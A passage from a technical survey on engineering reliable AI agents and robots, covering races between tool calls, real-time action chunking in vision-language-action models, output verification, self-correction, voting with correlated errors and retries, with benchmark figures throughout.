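Across the benchmark's eight kinds of event, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45.1 and the worst, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 19.2. Reference programs written for the individual events scored above 96, so the tasks were solvable. The low scores for repeated results and failures are harder to interpret because an agent that ended its run before the report arrived scored zero, and because each kind of event used different tasks.

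All nine models completed fewer tasks when reports arrived one at a time than when the software delivered them together at the end. The average completion rate fell from 29.7% to 26.0%, and eight of the nine models also used more tokens. In one task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a required set of plans was still in a subagent's workspace, and the shutdown that followed cancelled the subagent. Telling three of the models to rebuild their plan after every report raised their event scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

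### A race between the payment and the duplicate check

For the invoice agent, the most expensive race is between the payment and the duplicate check. Suppose the agent starts the order lookup and the duplicate check together for an invoice that somebody has already paid.

| Time | Without an ordering rule | With an ordering rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The order lookup and the duplicate check start | The same |
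| 5 s | The order arrives and matches the invoice | The same |
| 6 s | The agent requests the payment, and the bank starts it | The agent requests the payment, and the harness holds it |
| 7 s | The bank sends $4,800 | The payment is still on hold |
| 8 s | The check finds the earlier payment | The check finds the earlier payment, and the harness rejects the new one |

A payment may start only after the duplicate check for that invoice has finished and found no earlier payment. AsyncFC's ordering alone does not enforce this rule. If a developer labels the check as reading the payment records and the payment as changing them, AsyncFC will run the two in the order in which the model wrote them. But if the check ran first and found a duplicate, AsyncFC would not cancel the payment, because the check would still have succeeded as a tool call. And if the model had written the payment request first,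 the payment would run before the check.

A safer design makes the check's result a required input to the payment tool. The model can supply a future, and the software waits for its value before starting the payment. Ordinary code in the tool confirms that the result belongs to this invoice and reports no duplicate. The commit point in speculative tool calling would not replace this rule, because the clerk may finish speaking long before the check returns.

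Even this rule does not prevent a double payment when two agents receive copies of the same invoice, because both can check for an earlier payment before either pays. To avoid this, each agent could try to reserve the invoice number in a database that accepts only one reservation per invoice number, and pay only if the reservation succeeds.

### How well models use the waiting time

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncTool*, tested whether models can work on one task while they wait for a result in another. They started with 358 tasks, each with a fixed sequence of tool calls, and combined them into 712 sets of two or three unrelated tasks. In one set, the agent has to compare two files and rename one, convert a list of numbers into text, and comment on a social media post. The agent makes one call per turn. The software first replies that the result is not ready and supplies it some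 turns later, so the agent has to remember what it is waiting for.

Shi and colleagues scored 19 models on single steps, tasks and sets of tasks. For single steps, they compared the tools and arguments with a reference solution. A task counted as complete if the agent made the required calls and left the simulated environment in the right state. A set counted as complete only if every task in it was complete.

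| Model | Choice of tools (F1, out of 100) | Tasks completed | Sets completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.2 | 67.1% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1 | 62.1% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 60.7% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 86.1 | 56.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.1 | 29.3% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 12.5% | 1.3% |

(F1 combines the share of necessary tools that the model called with the share of its calls that were necessary.)

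The delays explain only part of the low scores in the last column, because an agent must also complete every task in a set to succeed. If GPT-4.1 completes 67.1% of tasks and its failures are independent, the product rule predicts that it will complete about 36% of the sets, close to the observed 38.1%. It completed about 49% of the pairs and 32% of the triples, both of which correspond to roughly 70% per task, so a third task hardly affected its work on the other two. Qwen3-8B's per-task success rate, estimated the same way, fell from about 45% in pairs to 37% in triples.

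However, the delays did lower performance, and longer delays lowered it more. Shi and colleagues also published results with immediate replies for a few open models. Weighted by the number of pairs and triples, these results imply that delays reduced the share of completed sets from about 13% to 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 16% to 7% for GLM-4-9B and from 13% to 5% for Llama 3.3 70B. For four proprietary models, the average fell from 34.9% when results took zero or one turn to 27.4% when they took two.

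Weaker models often made the next call in a task before the previous result had arrived, sometimes with invented arguments. Small models also forgot earlier tasks and worked only on the most recent one. Some agents confused the tasks, for example by trying to book a flight in the middle of a data-processing job, and rarely recovered. Some small models switched between tasks frequently but still completed few sets.

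The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current agents. The benchmark also measures delays in turns instead of seconds and does not test what happens when two calls change the same record.

### What interfaces and protocols specify

Feng and colleagues examined how model providers described parallel calls in their documentation as of January 2026. Some providers encouraged developers to run the calls at the same time but did not specify how to handle races or the failure of only some calls. Others showed example code that ran the calls one after another but did not guarantee that order. Developers who use such interfaces have to supply the ordering rules.

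*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that calls in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) block by default, so the agent waits for the result. Under the July 2026 specification, a server can instead return a task handle, which identifies the work in progress. The agent's software then checks the status at intervals until the task is completed, failed or cancelled. If the server needs more information, the status shows this, and the agent's software can send the answer without blocking.

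The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), an earlier, experimental version, let the agent's software poll for results and retrieve them later, but a server's request for more information still blocked that software. The proposal for the current version, *Tasks extension*, moves tasks out of the core protocol until the design has stabilised and enough developers have adopted it.

In the current version, a task counts as completed even if the tool returned an error as its result, so the harness has to read the result as well as the status. Cancellation in this version is only a request, and the task may still finish after the server acknowledges it. If the invoice agent tries to cancel a payment when the duplicate check returns, the acknowledgement does not mean the payment was stopped. The agent has to keep checking the task until it reaches a final status before telling the clerk whether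 the payment went through.

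## Acting in real time while the model is still computing

A robot's surroundings change while its model computes, unlike an invoice that a software agent is processing while it waits for a database. The robot's own position also changes if it keeps moving. As with non-blocking calls in software agents, the robot may then act on out-of-date information, but a harness cannot pause physical events such as a ball rolling.

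Many robots now use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images, the robot's state (such as its joint positions) and a written instruction into movements.

### Action chunks and the inference delay

A robot's controller carries out one small movement per control period, which lasts 20 milliseconds at 50 control steps a second. Most VLA models cannot compute a new movement that quickly, so they produce an action chunk, a short sequence of movements computed together from one observation. The robot might carry out 25 movements from a chunk of 50 before it switches to a new one.

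The inference delay d is the number of whole control steps that pass while the model computes:

d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋,

where δ is the computing time, Δt is the control period, and the brackets mean rounding down. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, give the example of π0, a VLA model that needs 76 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card. At 50 steps a second, d is ⌊76/20⌋ = ⌊3.8⌋ = 3. The chunk begins at the moment of the observation, so its first three actions are already out of date when it is ready. (Most of the fourth action's 20 milliseconds have gone too, but the formula ignores fractions of a step.)

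The delay also depends on where the model runs. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimates for π0 that range from 0 steps on a data-centre processor beside the robot to 13 steps on a slow cloud server reached over 4G.

### Stopping or carrying on

The simplest approach is to stop the robot while the model computes. In the example, the robot moves for 500 milliseconds and then stands still for 76, or 13% of the time. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out that the pauses also change how the robot moves, which puts the model in situations that its training did not cover.

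Stopping also makes the robot slow to react. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) calculate the longest reaction time, which occurs when something changes just after the camera has taken a picture. If L is the computing time and D is the time to carry out a chunk, a robot that stops to compute needs D + 2L, because it finishes the current computation, carries out the chunk and then computes again. A robot that computes continuously while it moves needs only 2L. In the example, these times are 652 and 152 milliseconds. Carrying out only five actions at a time would cut the stopping robot's reaction time to 252 milliseconds, but the robot would then stand still 43% of the time.

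Alternatively, the robot can continue with the old chunk while the model computes the next one. In the naive version, the robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready, skipping the outdated actions. This version has three faults.

- **Jumps between chunks.** The old chunk may take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Either path works, but switching halfway causes a sudden jerk, and averaging the two may steer the arm into the obstacle.
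- **Stale observations.** The model computes the new chunk from a picture taken before the robot carried out the last d actions. The robot and the objects around it may have moved since then.
- **No correction while a chunk runs.** The robot carries out the planned movements whatever happens. With 25 actions per chunk and a delay of three steps, the last action depends on a picture more than half a second old.

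### Fixing the actions already committed

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, mainly addresses the jumps. It works with models that generate a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining the whole sequence in several steps. At each step, the software estimates the finished chunk, compares it with what remains of the old one, and adds a correction that brings them closer. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how strongly each action is corrected.

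The correction takes time. In Black and colleagues' tests it raised the computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, which increases d from 3 to 4 in the example. With chunks of 50 actions, the method then works as follows:

1. After the robot has carried out 25 actions, the software takes the latest observation and starts computing a new chunk.
2. The robot will carry out four more old actions before the new chunk is ready. The software gives these a weight of 1, so that the new chunk starts with the same four movements.
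3. The next 21 actions overlap with the rest of the old chunk but can still change. Their weights fall from 0.89 for the fifth action to 0.19 for the fifteenth and almost 0 for the twenty-fifth.
4. The last 25 actions have no counterpart in the old chunk, so their weight is 0 and the model generates them freely.
5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot continues from its fifth action.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts. They measured throughput, the share of a task completed per unit of time. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not reduce real-time chunking's throughput, but the stopping robot's fell steadily. At these delays, averaging overlapping chunks shook the robot so much that it triggered the protective stop. Real-time chunking finished tasks sooner even when the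 researchers subtracted the pauses from the stopping robot's time, so it seems to have also made fewer mistakes. Without the added delay, its lead in throughput was not statistically significant.

A later version does this work during training. Agouzoul writes that the training software picks a random delay for each example, shows the model the correct actions for that period, and scores only the actions that follow. The model learns to continue from movements it cannot change, and it needs no extra computation when the robot runs. Both versions make the new chunk fit the old one, but the model still bases the new chunk on an outdated observation.

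### Predicting the state at execution time

VLASH gives the model the position the robot will have reached when the new chunk starts, which the software calculates from the movements already committed for the delay. If a gripper is at 10 centimetres and has three committed movements of 1 centimetre each, the model plans from 13 centimetres. The model still receives an old picture. Tang and colleagues found that VLA models tend to make little use of the robot's state, so they trained them on the same picture paired with several later states and the correct actions for each. The model then had to use the state to tell these examples apart.

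The VLASH paper tested its method in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator with tasks such as throwing and catching. At a delay of four steps, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of runs, compared with 51.2% for the naive version. These tests got the future state by running the simulator ahead, which is impossible with a real robot, so the real-robot tests used the commanded movements instead. A robot with VLASH returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves. It returned none when it stopped while the model computed, and none with the naive version or real-time chunking.

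*FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the old picture matters by giving models the true future picture, the true future state, or both on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. At a delay of 20 steps, the VLA model π0.5 succeeded 68.3% of the time with old inputs and 67.6% with only the state updated. With only the picture updated, it reached 95.8%, close to its 96.6% without delay. A smaller model, SmolVLA, needed both updates. It reached 77.6% with both but only 16.4% with the picture alone. When both inputs were up to date, the delay did not hurt either model's performance.

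A real robot can't access future pictures, so FutureRTC predicts them. One small network corrects the calculated state, since an arm does not follow its commands exactly. Another predicts the visual features that the VLA model would extract from the future picture, by shifting the current features along with the planned motion and filling in areas that the arm uncovers. This adds three to four milliseconds per chunk. At a delay of 20 steps, π0.5 succeeded 88.5% of the time with FutureRTC and 74.5% with VLASH. Jiang and colleagues warn that the prediction may fail when other things move independently, as a ball in flight does, because it relies on the robot's own motion.

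### Checking actions before they run

Predictions can be wrong, so *SAVE-WAM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks a robot's remaining actions using new images that arrive while it moves. The researchers tested the method on world-action models, which choose actions using predictions of future images.

The software divides a long chunk of actions into segments. While the robot carries out one segment, the software checks the next against a recent picture. It adds noise to the pending actions and has the model perform a single refinement step with the new picture. If that step moves the noisy actions back towards the pending ones, the pending actions still fit the situation and the robot carries them out. Otherwise, the software discards the rest of the chunk and computes a new one. The check takes much less computation than generating a chunk.

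| Method, on 50 simulated tasks | Average actions per chunk | Success rate | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping to think | 16 | 92.8% | 98.0 s |
| Carrying on, long chunks | 64 | 82.8% | 76.7 s |
| Carrying on, shorter chunks | 32 | 85.6% | 80.3 s |
| Carrying on, with checks | 31.6 | 92.8% | 91.4 s |

The robot replanned about equally often in the last two rows, so the seven-point improvement came from replanning at the right moments. The time saved was small in simulation, where the simulator took most of the time, but larger on a real robot. In a task where somebody moved a cube while the robot was reaching for it, pausing to compute and SAVE-WAM both succeeded 70% of the time, but SAVE-WAM took 33.4 seconds instead of 50.6. Executing long chunks without checks succeeded only 10% of the time.

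The check compares the pending actions with what the model would do now, so it cannot detect a mistake that the model would make again.

### How the methods compare

Agouzoul compared four remedies using the same underlying models: real-time chunking, training with simulated delay, VLASH and A2C2. A2C2 addresses the lack of correction while a chunk runs by adding a small network that uses the newest observation to adjust the next planned movement at every control step.

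On ten Kinetix tasks with chunks of 16 actions, A2C2 still succeeded more than 90% of the time at a delay of eight steps, while the naive version fell below 40%. Training with simulated delay outperformed the original real-time chunking at delays of two steps or more. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, real-time chunking barely improved on the naive version.

The ranking changed on LIBERO, where Agouzoul ran SmolVLA on 40 tasks at delays of up to 20 steps. Jiang and colleagues tested some of the same methods with SmolVLA on LIBERO, and the last column gives their results.

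| Method | Comparative study, no delay | Comparative study, 20 steps | FutureRTC study, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive version | about 61% | 10–12% | 56.2% |
| Real-time chunking | about 75% | about 20% | 58.7% |
| Training with simulated delay | 57–60% | 25–33% | 59.4% |
| VLASH | 57–61% | 49–56% | 61.9% |
| A2C2 | about 70% | about 58% | Not tested |
| FutureRTC | Not tested | Not tested | 69.4% |

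The two studies disagree most about the naive version. A likely reason is that Agouzoul simulated the delay on LIBERO by giving the model an old observation and then executing the chunk from its first action, so the robot made movements intended for 20 steps earlier. When Jiang and colleagues tried this too, the naive version's success rate fell from 56.2% to 0.7%. Agouzoul's comparative study may therefore exaggerate how much delay harms a robot that skips outdated actions.

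VLASH also had an advantage in Agouzoul's LIBERO test because it received true future states instead of calculated ones, so Agouzoul treats its score as an upper bound. In the FutureRTC study, VLASH was within about three and a half points of the naive version at delays of up to 15 steps, and about six points better at 20. But in that study Jiang and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own.

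A2C2 has the strongest evidence for handling long delays, since it performed best in both of Agouzoul's simulators. That study used no real robots and kept the delay constant within each test, whereas real delays vary with the network and processor load. Neither study compared A2C2 with FutureRTC or SAVE-WAM.

### When running without feedback helps

Many robots succeed more often when they carry out several actions before looking again, even in simulations without any delay. This challenges the assumption behind all these remedies that a robot does better with newer information. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these robots do better because their models have too little memory to imitate people.

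These models learn from human demonstrations but often see only the last one or two images. A person who pauses before grasping a table leg knows how long the pause has lasted, but one or two images don't show this, so a model that replans at every step may keep pausing. In the experiments, robots hovered over the table leg without grasping it, or switched back and forth between two ways of pushing an object until time ran out. Carrying out a longer run of actions before replanning commits the robot to one plan, which prevents both problems.

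To test the explanation, Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrators in four simulated tasks with programs or trained controllers whose actions depended only on what the model could see. The benefit of longer runs disappeared, and robots did best when they replanned at or near every step. In the furniture task, adding hidden plans and pauses of varying length to the program's behaviour restored the benefit.

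The usual explanation for the benefit is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. Zeng and colleagues found some support for this. With only 100 demonstrations, runs of four actions worked best even when the demonstrator had no hidden memory. But with 200 or more demonstrations, extra training data and corrections changed the best run length only slightly.

Giving the model more memory removed the need for long runs. In one real task, a two-armed robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle:

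| Pictures the model could see | Success with 2 actions per run | Success with 8 actions per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but a second real task, sliding a paper slip into a small bag, showed the same pattern. More memory did not always help: with two actions per run, success fell to 75% in both tasks when the model was given 12 pictures. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend longer memory with frequent replanning, and enough training data for the model to learn to use that memory.

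## Checking results before they are passed on

Checking a module's result before passing it on can stop many wrong values from spreading through a pipeline. If the result fails the check, the software returns it for another attempt or sends it to a person. The check may be a few lines of ordinary code, a comparison with a document, or a question to a language model. Any of these can accept a wrong result or reject a right one.

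### What a check buys

Three numbers determine how much a check helps: the module's error rate e, the share c of wrong results that the check catches, and the share f of right results that it rejects by mistake. Suppose the retrieval module returns the wrong purchase order 5% of the time, and a check catches 60% of the wrong orders but also rejects 5% of the right ones. Of 10,000 orders:

| | Accepted | Sent back | Total |
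|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 9,225 | 775 | 10,000 |

The share of accepted orders that are wrong is 200/9,225, or 2.2%. The check sends back 7.75% of all orders, and more than 60% of those were right. In general,

share of accepted results that are wrong = e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)),

share of all results sent back = ec + (1 − e)f.

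A check lowers the error rate among the results it passes on only if it rejects wrong results more often than right ones. As a module improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the results sent back. At an error rate of 1%, the same check would send back 5.55% of orders, and nearly nine in ten of those would be right.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the improvement in accuracy the verifier gain, which in the example is 97.8% − 95%, or 2.8 points. They compared predicted and actual gains for 144 solver-checker pairs, with the solver trying again until the checker accepted an answer. The prediction worked better when the solver had up to ten attempts than when it had up to three.

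The formula assumes that a new attempt is as likely to be right as the first. Suppose instead that the module gets the same 5% of orders wrong every time, and that the check has a 60% chance of catching each wrong attempt. If the software repeats the lookup until the check accepts an answer, it will eventually accept a wrong answer for every one of those orders. The loop therefore needs a limit, after which a person takes over.

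### Checks in ordinary code

Checks of format and type depend least on a model. Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, applied them to a whole plan before any of it ran. GPT-4o-mini received a data-processing task and chose steps from a fixed list of building blocks, such as reading or sorting a table. A program then checked seven things:

- every block in the plan exists;
- every connection joins two blocks in the plan;
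- each block's output has the type that the next block accepts;
- the connections do not form a loop;
- every block has a connection;
- every block after the first has exactly one input;
- all required settings are present.

If the plan passed, ordinary code assembled the program from prewritten templates.

PlanCompiler succeeded in all three runs on 278 of 300 tasks, compared with 202 for GPT-4.1 and 187 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote their programs freely. This lead must come mainly from PlanCompiler's prewritten blocks. The seven checks cannot explain it, because the system made no second attempt and a plan that failed a check counted as a failed task. The benchmark also suited the blocks. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from giving a column of counts a name other than "count", the name the relevant block assigns automatically. If those answers had been accepted, GPT-4.1 would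 have completed about 246 tasks.

PlanCompiler's checks stopped nine of its 22 failures before anything ran. These were type errors, such as passing a database connection to a block that expects a file path. The other 13 plans passed all seven checks, ran without an error message and produced the wrong output. In these plans the model had written its own database query in a free-text setting, and the program checked only that the setting was present.

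A builder can extend such checks by making optional settings required. Harikumar found during development that tables came out in the wrong order because the sorting direction was optional and had a default. Once the direction was required, the program could reject a plan that omitted it. An invoice agent's payment tool could likewise require a currency instead of assuming dollars.

### Tests and comparison with a source

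A format check accepts a total of $4,900 even if the correct total is $4,800. Catching the error requires other evidence, such as the line items, the purchase order or the scan. An action can be checked against the state it produces, such as the ledger entry after a payment. In the experiment on boundary checks, comparison with reference figures removed most of the planted errors.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much a perfect check could improve accuracy. They compared each answer with the correct one and asked the model to try again only if its answer was wrong, so c was 100% and f was 0. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 49% to 59% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. An agent in normal use has no answer key, but if it writes a program,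 tests can partly check whether the program is correct.

Tests cover only what their author thought of. Harikumar's original tests checked that a table had the right columns but not that its rows were in the right order, so a wrongly sorted table passed.

### A second model as judge

A builder can ask another model to judge an answer when no rule or record can settle whether it is right. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. The gain from checking was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and largest when it came from a different family. Checkers accepted wrong answers more often the more closely the solver's answers resembled their own.

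In a stricter test, *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them who had written each answer. Some judges are lenient and some models make convincing errors, so the analysis allowed for both. The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it.

A judge also has to be capable enough to find errors in the work it checks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the stronger models' answers.

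It is hard to tell whether a different model catches more errors because it is independent of the model that wrote the work or because it is a better reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reviewed the work no better than Opus 4.6 did. The best pair in this comparison missed more than 40% of the errors.

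The benefit of checking also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and logic than with factual recall, where confirming an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A judge could usefully check whether an invoice agent applied the delivery allowance correctly, but it would need the supplier's record to verify whose bank account the invoice names.

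### A model rereading its own answer

Asking a model to review its own answer is the easiest check to add and the least independent. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that this usually lowered accuracy when the model had no outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after a second. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

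Self-correction can make an accurate model less accurate, because most of its answers are already right. At 95.5% accuracy, changing one right answer in 20 to a wrong one lowers accuracy by 4.8 points, while correcting every wrong answer would raise it by only 4.5. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-correction by five models without extended reasoning improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In about 70% of the cases where a model made a right answer wrong, it had criticised a problem that did not exist.

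Where an error appears also matters. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) showed 14 non-reasoning models identical errors, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, the models' success at reaching the right answer was 64.5% lower when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. Moving an answer into a fresh context before the model reviews it may therefore help, and may also reduce self-conditioning. The benefit may be small, however, because models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had really made and left uncorrected, even when Tsui put those errors in the user's message.

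Reasoning models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek-R1 models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families. The reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their answers again in a separate step.

Reasoning models gain modestly from checking their answers as they write. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what eight of these models wrote on mathematics problems after reaching a first answer. This text took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, which is reasonable when that answer is right, but in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. In *Superficial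 Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers by checking them afterwards, each time by changing the format. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and made three correct answers wrong.

Self-correction works when a model can test its answer against explicit conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of task, including SAT, a logic puzzle in which values that satisfy a list of conditions are hard to find but easy to check, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

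| Model | SAT: answers fixed | SAT: answers spoiled | Exam: answers fixed | Exam: answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

(The percentages are shares of all questions. Gemini Pro is version 3 on SAT and version 2.5 on the exam.)

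Self-correction raised every model's score on the exam, but mainly because the models had few right answers to lose. DeepSeek V3.1 initially got 13.5% right, then changed well over half of those answers to wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a fifth of its answers from right to wrong or the reverse, for a net gain of 1.2 points. The comparison also gave self-correction two or three calls to the model and the baseline only one. A fair test would let the baseline use the extra calls for something else, such as voting.

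### Voting and shared errors

To hold a vote, the software asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Suppose three voters each err 5% of the time, independently, and that wrong answers always match. The majority is wrong if two or three voters err:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007, or 0.7%.

Suppose that a fifth of the errors are shared, so that on 1% of questions all three voters give the same wrong answer. On the rest, each voter errs independently about 4% of the time, and the majority is wrong about 0.5% of the time. The majority's total error rate is then about 1.5%, twice as high as before. Adding voters would reduce only the 0.5% that comes from independent errors.

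Huang and colleagues found that a model's errors can be far from independent. GPT-3.5 answered 76.7% of GSM8K questions correctly with one attempt and 88.2% with a vote among nine. If its errors had been independent, voting among nine would have scored at least 96%. Some questions were too hard for it, however often it tried. Voting did better than having copies of the model debate, which scored 83.0% with the same number of responses.

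Using different models helps only partly, because models often make the same mistakes. Song cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (a different group from the one that compared arrangements of agents). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, they would do so a third of the time by chance. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

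Patel and colleagues make much larger claims that depend on independence. Their Six Sigma Agent divides a task into small actions, collects five answers for each, groups similar answers and accepts the largest group. If the vote is too close, the agent collects up to 13 answers. In one case it compared an invoice with a contract, and the vote overruled an answer in which a column had been added up wrongly. With models that each err 5% of the time, they report 3.4 errors per million actions, which is the target in Six Sigma, a method of quality control in manufacturing.

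The paper's appendix calculates the figure from the formula for independent errors, not from observed failures. The calculation is also wrong because it assumes 13 votes on every action, which gives about 1.0 error per million. The agent starts with only five votes, and at least four of these would be wrong in about 30 of every million actions. If the wrong answers matched, as the formula assumes, the agent would accept them without asking for more votes.

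Shared errors make a much bigger difference. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of models from different families. Their formula treats this as an 8% chance that all the voters are right or wrong together. If each voter is wrong 5% of the time, shared errors alone give an error rate of 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. Patel and colleagues also state that the design can tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but their formula gives a limit of about 0.00005 for 13 votes. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share.

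### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on a task where the voters rarely made the same errors. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

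MAKER uses a new call to GPT-4.1 mini for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The software repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

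p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At 99.9% accuracy per reply, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without error, and a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. MAKER used a lead of three and got every move right. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

The software also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted instead of repairing them. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Such replies were rare, but they tended to occur on the same steps, where they could have outvoted the right answer. Even with these replies discarded, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

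The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt gave the model a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the model never had to plan. The steps were small and nearly uniform, and each call received the complete position. Every step had exactly one right answer, so the software could count votes by exact match. When Meyerson and colleagues ran a sample of 10,000 steps twice, no step was wrong both times.

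An invoice agent meets few of these conditions. Several calls may all misread a blurred 4 as a 9, and two correct descriptions of a discrepancy may use different words. Voting is more promising for narrow questions, such as whether an invoice's line items add up to its total, but ordinary code can answer that with one calculation.

### Where to put checks and what they cost

Suppose the owner of the invoice agent can afford only one check, which catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of right results. The software makes a fresh attempt after each rejection. With the error rates from the earlier example (2% in perception, 5% in retrieval, 3% in reasoning and 1% in action), the result depends on where the check goes:

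| Check | Invoices handled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| On perception only | 90.5% |
| On retrieval only | 92.1% |
| On reasoning only | 91.0% |
| Just before payment, on the work of all three | 94.7% |

The check before payment does best because it can catch errors from three modules. To catch 60% of them, it needs the scan, the order and the policy as well as the decision. Without these, it may catch far fewer, since errors become harder to detect as they pass through a pipeline. It would still match the check on retrieval if it caught a third of all errors. A check after payment could find an error but not prevent it.

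Whether a check is worth its price depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a model's check costs 2 cents per invoice and a clerk's time costs $4 per rejected invoice. In the first example, 7.75% of invoices are rejected, so the total is $0.02 + 0.0775 × $4, or $0.33 per invoice. The check catches an error in 3% of invoices, so it pays for itself if an undetected error costs more than about $11 on average. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% would lower that threshold to about $6.

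Checks written in ordinary code cost so little that they can be run on every result. All the model calls for PlanCompiler's 300 tasks cost $0.36, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1, because the fixed blocks allowed a cheaper model to do the planning. However, PlanCompiler took 9.4 seconds per task instead of 5.1. Voting multiplies the number of calls, but they can run in parallel. Patel and colleagues report that five parallel calls take about 47% longer than one, because the software waits for the slowest. Requesting more votes only when the first five disagreed added about 18% to the cost. An owner can similarly save money by running the cheap checks first and using the second model only on results that pass them.

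## Retries, restarts and fallbacks

When a tool returns an error or a result fails a check, the agent can try again, start over, use a substitute or ask a person for help. Retrying takes the fewest resources, but it works well only for some faults.

### What a retry can achieve

The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also gives the chance that a call succeeds within k attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the invoice agent's order lookup fails 10% of the time, allowing up to three attempts should raise its success rate from 90% to 99.9%. This holds only if the fault is transient, the attempts are independent and the software can detect success.

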